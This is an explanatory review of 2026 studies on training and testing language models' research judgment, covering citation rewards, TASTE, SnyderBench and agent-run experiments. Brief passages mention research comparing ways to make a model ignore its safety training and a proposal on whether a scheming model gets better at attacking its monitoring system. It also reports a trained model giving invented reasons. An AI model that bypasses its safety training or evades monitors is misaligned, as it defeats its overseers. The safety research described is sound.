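In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to avoid the cost of experts. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had far more citations than the other. They showed a model the titles and abstracts and rewarded it for picking the more cited paper. This reward was verifiable because it replaced quality, which is hard to define, with popularity, which a program can check by looking up the citation counts.

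The table shows the larger model's accuracy before and after this training. The model sees each pair of papers in both orders, and its answer counts as correct only if it picks the right paper both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25 percent.

| What the model had to predict | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025, after that period | 71.7 | 83.1 |
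| Citations in physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The gain held fully on later papers and partly in other fields. It also remained when Tong and colleagues compared papers connected with the same academic, so the model had not just learned to recognize famous names. But the last row suggests that the model partly learned what gets noticed.

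Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model wrote several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's share of wins became its reward. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the original in 81.5 percent of cases. When an ordinary model without citation training served as the judge, the figure was 73.0 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on citations. No one tested the ideas, and a model trained on one language model's preferences may just learn what other language models prefer.

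Journal decisions are another possible training signal. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trains models on which journal accepted a paper, information that is available much sooner than the paper's citation count. The method has not yet been tried in the natural sciences, where journal rankings may mean something different.

### Learning from experiments that somebody ran

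Experimental results are less open to dispute than preferences. Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and recorded which had worked better on several benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had worked better, let it search older papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended.

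Accuracy rose from about 52 to 77 percent. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4 percent, while the majority vote of five specialists scored 48.9 percent, no better than chance. The system's test was harder, because it had to give the right answer with the ideas in both orders. On the 35 unpublished ideas, which gave 33 usable comparisons, it scored 63.6 percent. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the score is well below 77 percent. Published papers mostly report ideas that worked, so their results may be easier to predict.

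It is hard to extract what the model had learned. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell to 48 percent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* had more success with reasoning. It trained much smaller models on leaderboard results and reached 77.1 percent accuracy in language processing. But under reinforcement learning, one version stopped giving reasons, and another often said that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

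These small models scored 67.5 percent on the test set that Wen, Si and colleagues built, but only 46 to 49 percent on recent results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The untrained model had scored under 13 percent on those results, mostly because it changed its answer when the order of the options changed. A model that chose at random but always kept to its choice would score 50 percent, so much of the apparent gain could come from consistency rather than knowledge.

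Agents' own records are another source of outcomes. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for points where two attempts at the same task diverged and only one succeeded, or where an agent abandoned one approach for another that worked. They turned 502 such points into questions about which direction to take. The best model answered 59.7 percent correctly with the options shown in both orders. Average accuracy across 14 models was 62.3 percent when the record up to that point already contained a decisive fact, but 21 percent when the deciding evidence came only after substantial further work. More time to reason made no difference.

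Pan and colleagues also trained a model on these choices. A teacher model that knew which direction had succeeded wrote reasons for choosing it, and a student model learned to reason similarly without knowing the outcome. The student made better choices on unseen tasks and completed more programming tasks. But if the deciding evidence did not exist at the time of the choice, a student could learn at most which kinds of approach usually work.

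These records seldom show how untried ideas would have turned out. Kanke's study did run every experiment its agents proposed, including those they ranked last, but a few hundred experiments make a small training set.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system to test research ideas in bulk. One part turns a written idea into changes to existing code, another finds free processors, and a third runs the experiment and returns the score. They used it to try to improve a small model's accuracy in mathematics and to shorten the time needed to train another small model to a given standard.

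The first method was a search that left the models unchanged. In each round, Claude or GPT-5 received earlier ideas and their scores, then either combined the successful ones or proposed something different. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the first problem from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the best student result on the same problem in a Stanford course. On the second problem, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

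Reinforcement learning was less successful. Si and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each idea according to its score and gave no reward for ideas that failed to run. On the mathematics problem, the average score rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent, but the best score in each batch did not improve. On the other problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of the 128 in a batch near the end. The model's reasoning also grew shorter over training, probably because longer reasoning led to complicated ideas that often failed to run.

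The reward favored reliable ideas over risky ones. An idea that always scores 50 does better on average than a risky kind that scores 90 one time in ten and otherwise fails, but a researcher who can try many ideas and keep the best result would prefer the risky kind. Penalizing similar ideas did not clearly help in early trials. Si and colleagues did not check whether the winning ideas worked on larger models or other data, so even a reward based on real experiments measured success only in one small setting.

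### Hoping that skill carries over

Developers would not need to find a substitute for a checking program if training on mathematics and code also improved models' judgment in other subjects. This is plausible, since noticing a contradiction or giving up on a bad approach is useful in any subject.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far skill carries over between mathematics and open-ended conversation. They trained copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. Training on mathematics with an automatic check raised the model's score on a test of open-ended requests from 4.3 to 29.9 percent. Training on conversation, with a reward model scoring the responses, raised it to 61.2 percent. It also improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did (79.2 against 79.8 percent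 on one test). Another model, trained with automatic checks on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 percent on the open-ended test.

Some skill therefore carries over from checkable tasks, but more of the same training doesn't seem to close the gap. The experiment is only indirect evidence about research, since helpful conversation is a different skill. A language model also graded the open-ended test, and it may share biases with the reward model. Pan and colleagues' results nevertheless support the same conclusion. Among 11 models, success at fixing real software explained 39 percent of the variation in how well they chose between directions. The four best at fixing software scored within 4 points of each other on that test, but their scores for choosing directions differed by almost 11 points.

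### When judging is easier than producing

Rubric graders and reward models can improve a model's research only if judging research is easier than doing it. In mathematics, where software can check proofs, judging is far easier, and a judge can be used to train a model far more capable than itself.

Goel and colleagues created such a difference by giving the grader a rubric that the model in training could not see. Fan and colleagues and Pan and colleagues created it by giving the grader the benefit of hindsight. In each case, somebody had already done the research. A new question has no finished paper to take a rubric from and no outcome to reveal, so the grader has to rely on its own understanding. The specialists did no better than chance at picking the more successful idea, which suggests that this can be very hard even for experts.

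John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has pointed out that some judgments are much easier to confirm than others. If a researcher asks a model whether an analysis is missing any key concept and the model names one, the researcher can usually confirm that it is missing. But the researcher has no way to confirm an answer that the analysis looks fine. Wentworth says he has had this problem when models failed to mention that an idea he showed them was confused.

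Software tests can reveal bugs but cannot prove that there are none. Developers still train models on them, with good results. But users often discover software bugs when they run the program, whereas a confused concept can persist for years in a field that has no firm test of success.

This makes it difficult to train a good critic. A developer can reward a model for every flaw a person confirms, but when the model reports no flaws, the right reward depends on whether the work has any, which is what the developer wanted the model to find out. Rewarding these reports teaches the model to approve everything, and penalizing them teaches it to quibble.

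Developers could plant errors in sound papers and count how many the model misses. They could also accept a model that overlooks no more flaws than human reviewers do, and test it on old papers whose flaws were discovered later. Both methods would train a critic to find the kinds of mistakes people already know about, but developers can't plant an error that depends on a concept nobody in the field has thought of.

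## Tests scored by agreement with experts

Funders and journals mostly rely on experts to decide which research deserves money and attention. Several studies from 2026 also use expert judgment to evaluate language models. In some, a model judges research and its score depends on how often experts agree with it, while in others, experts judge what the model proposes.

### Choosing between research proposals

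Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark to test whether models can tell a promising AI safety project from a weak one. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what question might have prompted each proposal, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After some selection, 45 questions remained, with three proposals each. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a scheming model might attempt but evaluators had never thought to test. One proposal for answering it was to measure whether a model gets better at attacking a monitoring system after reading records of its own earlier sessions inside that system.

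Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, each with one researcher's preference as the right answer.

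Human performance was estimated by comparing these answers with scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. The two matched 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the answers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would match 50 percent of the time, so the researchers were 27 points above chance and Fable 5 was 10 points above it. Fable 5's margin over chance was therefore 37 percent of the researchers' margin.

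That fraction is very uncertain. As Baig and colleagues point out, with only 92 pairs, each model's score has an error of about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 could be anywhere from no better than chance to 20 points above it. The human figure could have been anywhere from 70 to 82 percent, depending on which pairs they dropped to meet the limit of ten appearances per proposal. Four proposals still appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs that include none of them, researchers matched the answers about 70 percent of the time and Fable 5 matched them 62 percent of the time, so Fable 5 achieved 12 of the researchers' 20 points above chance. The models tested date from July 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

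Some of the errors had little to do with research judgment. In only 18 pairs did both proposals answer the same question. On those pairs, Fable 5 chose correctly 31 percent of the time when it could see the question and 47 percent when it could not. The models tended to favor whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although both they and the researchers had been told to judge the idea itself. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on pairs from different questions when it could see the questions.

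Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and, separately, which was more novel. The models' answers about importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but hardly at all with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their answers about novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own. So the models could detect something that correlated with the researchers' choices, but it had almost no influence on their own preferences. A developer could probably correct that more easily than an inability to detect it.

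The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the summary by Baig and colleagues objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Real selection meetings can be hurried too. In December 2025, the team entered two language-model proposals, chosen from 40, in the first round of selection for the fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

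### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

In philosophy and in forecasting the risks of future AI, experts may never agree on the conclusion, but they may still agree about particular arguments, because someone who rejects a position can recognize that an objection to it is confused. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses such agreement to test models on questions that have no checkable answer. The index combines three benchmarks.

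The largest test, LMCA, counts for 60 percent. It contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts that each defend a position, on subjects such as decision theory and the risks of AI. A model rates the arguments and is scored on how close its ratings are to a human expert's. According to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the expert mainly rates how central the disputed point is to the position, how successfully the argument attacks that point, and whether the argument's claims are correct. The expert also rates how clear the argument is, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it sticks to one issue, then gives an overall rating.

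*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used a smaller version of the dataset, sets out one way of turning the differences into a penalty. All ratings run from 0 to 1, and Δ stands for the difference between the model's rating and the expert's:

penalty = 0.5|Δ overall| + 0.2|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δ clarity| + 0.1|Δ correctness| + 0.05|Δ irrelevance| + 0.05|Δ single issue|

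Suppose an expert thinks an argument attacks a central point (0.8) but does so badly (0.25), and gives it 0.3 overall. A model agrees that the point is central (0.8) but thinks the attack succeeds (0.75), and gives the argument 0.6 overall. If the other ratings match, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.23. When the expert finds an argument too unclear, only the overall and clarity ratings count.

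The second benchmark, ACCoRD, counts for 20 percent and tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A. Checking this requires no expert opinion about A, but it has the same weakness as Regnault's comparisons of thermometers, since a model can be consistently wrong. The last 20 percent comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behavior or the model is dealing with copies of itself. Specialists can work out the answers to these questions, and Fable 5 answered 98 percent of them correctly.

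Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index in August 2026, 73.6, where guessing scores 0. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. They expect even a perfect judge to get only about 85 on LMCA because human ratings are noisy. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other two components 20% each, so perfect scores on those two would give a total of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect that LMCA will stop distinguishing between the best models around the summer of 2027.

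Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the arguments have only one. Caspar Oesterheld, who rated the other 16, wrote most of the DTBench questions, and Cooper checked them. A model that shares these two researchers' blind spots would score higher as a result. The best evidence that the standard isn't purely personal comes from about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently and then discussed for seven or eight hours in total. On arguments with several raters, people agreed with each other considerably more than models agreed with them. This shows that other people share Cooper's standards, though the raters may have had similar training.

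Opus 5 led this index but scored only 51 percent on TASTE, possibly because most of what is needed to assess an argument is on the page, whereas assessing a research proposal also requires guessing how an experiment will turn out. The wording of the test also mattered. In the main version of TASTE, Baig and colleagues asked models to predict what a particular researcher had preferred. When they asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 scored 62 percent and Fable 5 stayed at 60. TASTE has errors of about 10 points, so its scores cannot establish which of the two models has better judgment.

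### Better designs than questions

Research taste includes producing ideas as well as judging other people's. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) had models produce their own ideas. They noted that METR had begun testing models on critiques of philosophical arguments, and wanted to try something similar in a messy empirical field. They named the test SnyderBench after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former advisor.

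Hall and Myers gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for a study of cause and effect in American politics, and more than 260 were usable. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models, and the others were PhD candidates chosen because they did not know Snyder's work well. The graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming that nobody yet knew the answers, which study would teach people more about something important.

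Early models did badly on design. GPT-4 beat Snyder in only 9 percent of comparisons, because it tended to propose comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, and such states usually differ in many other ways. In 2026 the models began to look for natural experiments, in which some accident has separated otherwise similar people or places, and nearly all the new models beat Snyder. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93 percent of its comparisons, according to a summary for the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*).

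The results for the questions were different. According to 杨, only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Snyder, and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons. Astra 6.1 and 6.2 did worse on questions than some of the cheaper models, although their designs were excellent.

The comparison of designs is somewhat unfair to Snyder. He had to find data and make the analysis work, while a model can propose a natural experiment without anybody checking whether the records exist. But this advantage doesn't explain the large improvement since GPT-4, because GPT-4 had it too.

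Hall and Myers suggest two explanations for the weaker questions: models may not yet have learned what makes a question important, or there may be no fact about importance to learn. They lean toward the second because the human graders did not consistently agree on the questions' quality. The graders did not know who had asked which question, so even if people value a research question partly because a person asked it, as they value a handmade gift, the graders could have favored Snyder's for this reason only if they could somehow tell which were Snyder's.

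It is also difficult to explain the result by disagreement alone. If graders were choosing at random, the models would win about half of the comparisons. But Hall and Myers say that graders found many of the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's, so something must have influenced their choices. It could be importance, which graders judge poorly in any one pair but well enough to affect the total over hundreds. It could also be something unrelated to importance, such as the way people phrase a question when they already know that the study worked. Asking graders to assume that nobody knows the answer does not remove such clues from the wording.

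### Hypotheses from scientists' own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used far more judges in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted from each preprint the puzzle its authors had set out to solve, leaving out their hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses about the puzzle, and the preprint's authors rated five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings.

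The models seldom proposed that something would have no effect. Human authors did not propose this very often either, but every model did it much less often, including one that could search the web. Bao and colleagues think this is because journals publish few negative results. Researchers know of many ideas that failed, but mostly through abandoned notebooks and conversation, so the knowledge never reaches a model's training data. This explanation fits what Collins found about unpublished knowledge in laser physics, although the survey did not test it. Users can ask a model for null hypotheses, but only if they already suspect that one is needed.

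Models that answered without reasoning first also tended to produce similar hypotheses about the same puzzle, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as those of the human authors. Since all 26 models are now old and reasoning has become standard, this lack of variety may be less of a concern than the failure to propose null results, which reasoning reduced only a little.

An increase in an idea's probability rating raised the scientists' willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as an equal increase in its novelty rating. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for the quality ratings. Senior scientists rated the quality of the models' ideas about the same as junior scientists did, but were less willing to work on them.

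These scientists were unusually well qualified to judge because each had already worked on the puzzle, but for the same reason they were not neutral. Someone who has just published evidence for one explanation is likely to consider similar explanations probable, and the scientists did rate hypotheses like their own as more likely to be true.

### Models in place of the experts

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Bao and colleagues checked whether other models could stand in for the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, even when the model could search the literature. The models gave most hypotheses moderately high marks, while the scientists used the ends of the scale more often. The models also rated hypotheses from language models as much more novel than the scientists did. Judging novelty is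 particularly hard to automate. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in how the question is set up can produce very different verdicts.

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. It gives every hypothesis a score r, and treats the probability that a scientist prefers hypothesis 1 to hypothesis 2 as

P = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

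When two items have equal scores, the chance that a scientist prefers the first is 50 percent. If the first scores one point higher, the chance rises to 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' actual preferences more probable, and pushes two scores further apart if the scientist's ratings were far apart. The model learned separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability.

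The trained model correctly predicted 57 to 68 percent of the preferences it had not seen, depending on the field and the quality being judged. Bao and colleagues report an advantage of up to 27 percent over leading models, but its size depends on how the other models judged the hypotheses. Those that scored each hypothesis separately were right only 30 to 55 percent of the time. The lowest figures are probably due to ties, because these models gave almost everything the same score. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research was right 59 to 61 percent of the time when it compared two hypotheses directly, although its answers changed when the researchers reworded the question.

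The trained model also exceeded the rate at which human reviewers agree with each other, which Bao and colleagues put at 61 percent. However, that figure comes from reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, not from scientists rating the same hypotheses. It roughly indicates how much experts agree, but doesn't show that the model judges hypotheses better than a second scientist would. The gain from training, from 57 to 68 percent, is still useful because a fairly small model at that level can help sort a long list of ideas.

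Separate models for each field sometimes did better. In biology, a model trained only on biologists' ratings judged novelty correctly 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the general model. If this reflects a real difference in taste between fields, an average over all scientists doesn't represent any one scientist's taste.

### What filtering removes

The TASTE researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time when they scored proposals individually. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, their confident preferences matched those of other researchers 68 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of people in a different pair, so the 68 percent does not simply reflect partners persuading each other. Averaging the partners' original scores did not raise agreement, so the discussions must have added something the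 individual scores lacked.

Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 of the disagreements by main cause. In 32 percent, somebody misread the proposal, found the text confusing or did not know about earlier work. Discussion can clear up such problems, and a benchmark is better without them. In another 23 percent, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Discussion can clarify these last two kinds of disagreement, but only further research could settle the one about predictions, and perhaps nothing could settle the one about weighting.

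TASTE keeps only confident judgments and large differences in score, which removes both the mistakes and the real disputes. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question after discussion came from a confident researcher. In the pairs that are kept, one proposal looks plainly better to someone who knows the area. A model should be able to recognize the better proposal, so a low score is evidence of poor judgment. A high score would be less informative, because researchers seldom need help with choices that seem obvious to them.

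Leaving the disputed pairs in would not solve the problem. In a separate comparison, researchers preferred human proposals to a model's about half of the time. But they also agreed with each other only about half of the time, so they would probably have produced the same result even if the proposals had differed in quality. Baig and colleagues attributed most of the result to noise.

### Poor judgment, or nothing to be right about

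Even after filtering, 77 percent agreement has at least two possible explanations. One is that each pair contains a better proposal and researchers recognize it imperfectly. If each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, so p ≈ 0.87.

A model that always picked the better proposal would match the answers 87 percent of the time. Fable 5 matched them 60 percent of the time, which implies it picks the better proposal 64 percent of the time.

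The other explanation is that every researcher recognizes the better proposal in 54 percent of the pairs, while in the other 46 percent neither proposal is better and researchers choose at random. They would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 54 + 23 = 77 percent. No model could score higher than 77 percent on average, however good its judgment.

The disagreement probably reflects both noise and differences in taste, and the rate of agreement alone cannot show how much of each. Asking the same researchers again would help separate the two. If they often reverse their own preferences, their scores contain a lot of noise. If each researcher is consistent but they differ from one another, they have different tastes, and a model would have to be told whose to follow. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) took a step in this direction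 by having scientists rate the same idea in two waves, to see whether they became stricter or began to value different qualities. Even stable disagreement would not prove that there is no right answer. Caloric theorists disagreed steadily for years about how to correct De Luc's mixtures, although the temperature had a correct value.

### Agreement and convention

A model can also agree with experts by learning their habits. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier scores, some models reasoned that a certain researcher usually gave a 3 and disliked projects that relied on synthetic data. That may well describe the researcher accurately, but it is no reason to think a project is bad. About 40 percent of the answers in TASTE come from one researcher's preferences, so learning that person's habits could raise a model's score considerably.

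Habits that a whole field shares are harder to notice, because asking more experts doesn't expose them. The scientists in the survey preferred probable ideas to novel ones and liked hypotheses that resembled their own. These preferences make sense for someone whose single career and limited budget leave room for few failures. An agent that can run hundreds of cheap experiments should take more risks, and a reward model trained on the scientists' willingness to pursue ideas would train it not to. Bao and colleagues instead trained theirs on the three ratings of quality, which partly avoids this problem, though the scientists' own hypotheses influenced those ratings too. Bao and colleagues also accept that copying a community's current taste is easier than copying the arguments that change it.

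A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong. TASTE contains 16 pairs on which most of the other researchers disagreed with the official answer. Fable 5 chose the official answer on 56 percent of them, but nobody knows whether the official answers are right, because no one has carried out the projects.

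## Tests scored by what happened afterwards

Carrying out a proposal reveals more about it than rating it again, but it takes so much work that few studies have tried it. An easier option is to wait until a field has published its next papers and compare them with what a model proposed.

### Ideas before and after somebody tried them

The best-known comparison of research ideas from experts and a language model began with ratings. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 language-processing researchers to each write one idea for improving a language model's results by changing its prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. After every idea was put into the same style, 79 researchers reviewed a selection without knowing whether an expert or the model had written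 each one. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the experts' ideas 4.84.

The experts did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of them came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of their past ideas. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

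In the second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the experts'. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not reveal their source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored blind. The table shows the ideas' average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried them out.

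| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures, erasing the model's advantage. The model's ideas finished slightly behind, but the experiment included so few ideas that the difference could be due to chance.

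Reviewers who read only a proposal often assumed the method would work. Once there were results, they noticed that it barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. The model also tended to propose large studies with human participants, which excited reviewers. In six cases the researchers replaced the human studies with automatic grading to save time and money, but scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly further when Si and colleagues left those six out. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, since the model's ideas in the second experiment started about half a point higher on expected effectiveness than its ideas in the first experiment as a whole.

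The comparison between people and models is now mostly of historical interest because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date. The finding about ratings probably still applies. Scores given before and after the research was carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was negative for excitement about the model's ideas. Tests like TASTE and SnyderBench rely on the same sort of judgment about research that nobody has carried out.

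### Running every proposal

This test takes 100 hours per idea, so nobody is going to repeat it for every new model. In October 2026 Kanke ran a version in which agents, rather than people, did all the work. Kanke's agents had to find their own questions, whereas TasteVal and the systems that train models on executed ideas give models a problem to solve.

Six models each read seven language-processing papers published in August or September, too recently to have attracted much follow-up work. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team, with two instances proposing experiments, a third criticizing them and a fourth choosing. Each time, it proposed five small experiments to show whether a direction deserved more investment. It also stated in advance what result would count as a success, estimated the probability of that result, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were.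 One model's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments. A separate agent attempted all of them, using a single GPU for at most 45 minutes each, and 412 produced a result.

Three language models then audited the results. Kanke counted an experiment as sound if most auditors thought it followed its plan and had valid evidence. It counted as valuable if the median auditor gave it at least 2 out of 3 for research value, and as new if neither of two models that searched the literature found close prior work. By these standards, 194 experiments were sound, valuable and new.

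An experiment could easily be new because the papers were only weeks old. Kanke therefore also asked three model reviewers whether each experiment went beyond its paper and whether other researchers would have thought of it. Only 73 of the 194 built on the paper or opened a new direction and were also ideas that at least two reviewers thought few or none of ten researchers would have listed. Of all the experiments that ran, 5 percent opened a new direction. One of the papers included an argument that its method for faster text generation gave correct results, and the four larger models put the same check of that argument first in all eight of their sets.

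GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of all the experiments that went beyond their paper in a non-obvious way. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the papers, and the reviewers more often recommended following their experiments with a larger study.

A researcher with a limited budget can run only some of these experiments, so research taste should show in the rankings. The agents' first choice was also the auditors' favorite in 38 percent of the sets, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. However, agents often chose the experiment they had written first, which was usually an obvious one, and always choosing that one would have worked about as well. The agents' choices did better than this rule by an estimated 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −8 to 15. The agents may have some skill in ranking, but the study did not find any.

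Kanke scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, then averaged the scores. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the result occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. The agents averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have got by always forecasting the success rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the five plans, did about as well, so the agents' search of the literature and the code had not measurably improved their forecasts.

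Whether an experiment succeeded also depended on how strict the agent's criteria were. Four sets included a test of whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three of the experiments passed because their agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because its agent had required 8. Experiments from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol met their own criteria only 25 percent of the time, partly because these models usually required the result to clear the threshold even after allowing for statistical error.

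The experiments therefore established what happened, but Kanke left language models to judge whether it was worth finding out. Two of the three auditors were also among the models that proposed and ran the experiments. In a check on ten experiments, the auditors caught eight of the ten errors another model had planted and raised no false alarms. But an auditor can spot errors well and still favor conventional research. The auditors ranked obvious follow-ups higher, as did the models that judged the plans beforehand, so an agent that chose less obvious experiments might have scored worse. No human researchers did the same task, so nobody knows whether they would have ranked their own ideas better.

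### What a field did next

Zhong and colleagues looked instead at what researchers chose to work on. For IdeaTaste, published in November 2026, they collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had six models write research proposals from it. The areas ranged from machine learning systems, a large and established field, to automated research, a small and new one. They compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from those areas that appeared between January and August 2026. The six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, but none of them was among the strongest models.

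The main measure, MATCH-IDEA, is the extent to which the proposals cover the ideas in the human papers. A language model first summarizes each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and another model judges under each heading whether any of them agrees with the paper. Rare agreements count for more. If a fraction p of the human papers agree under a heading with at least one of the five human papers most like them, that heading has the weight

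w = −log₂ p.

In automated research, 19.1 percent of papers shared their problem with a similar paper and 4.5 percent shared their approach, so the weights are about 2.4 for the problem and 4.5 for the approach. A paper's score is the total weight of the headings that some proposal matched, divided by the total weight of all five headings. MATCH-IDEA is the average of these scores over all the human papers.

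When Zhong and colleagues scored the human papers against each other, the scores ranged from 10.5 to 13.9 percent, depending on the area. The models averaged 18 percent of this human level. They did somewhat better at citing the same literature, at 26 percent of the human level. No group of proposals reached half the human level on either measure.

The comparison favors the human papers, which had between 1,135 and 5,187 others to match, while the models usually had 300 proposals. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, but the scores rose slowly and leveled off far below the human level. Researchers could also read each other's work during 2026, while the models had literature only up to 2025. For these reasons, Zhong and colleagues treat the human level as a reference line rather than a competing score.

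The models came closer to the human papers on broad directions than on how to pursue them. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly covered the human papers' range of tasks and methods when it had assigned topics and could read earlier proposals, but it covered only about half of their task-method combinations. The table shows how often human papers in this area had a match under four of the headings when the models had no assigned topic.

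| Compared with | Problem (%) | Motivation (%) | Approach (%) | Research plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 19.10 | 38.29 | 4.49 | 2.99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.95 | 14.96 | 3.35 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.11 | 3.43 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Human papers also share problems more often than approaches, so part of the pattern is not specific to models. Relative to the human results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was still weaker on approaches than on problems, but Llama 4 Scout was not.

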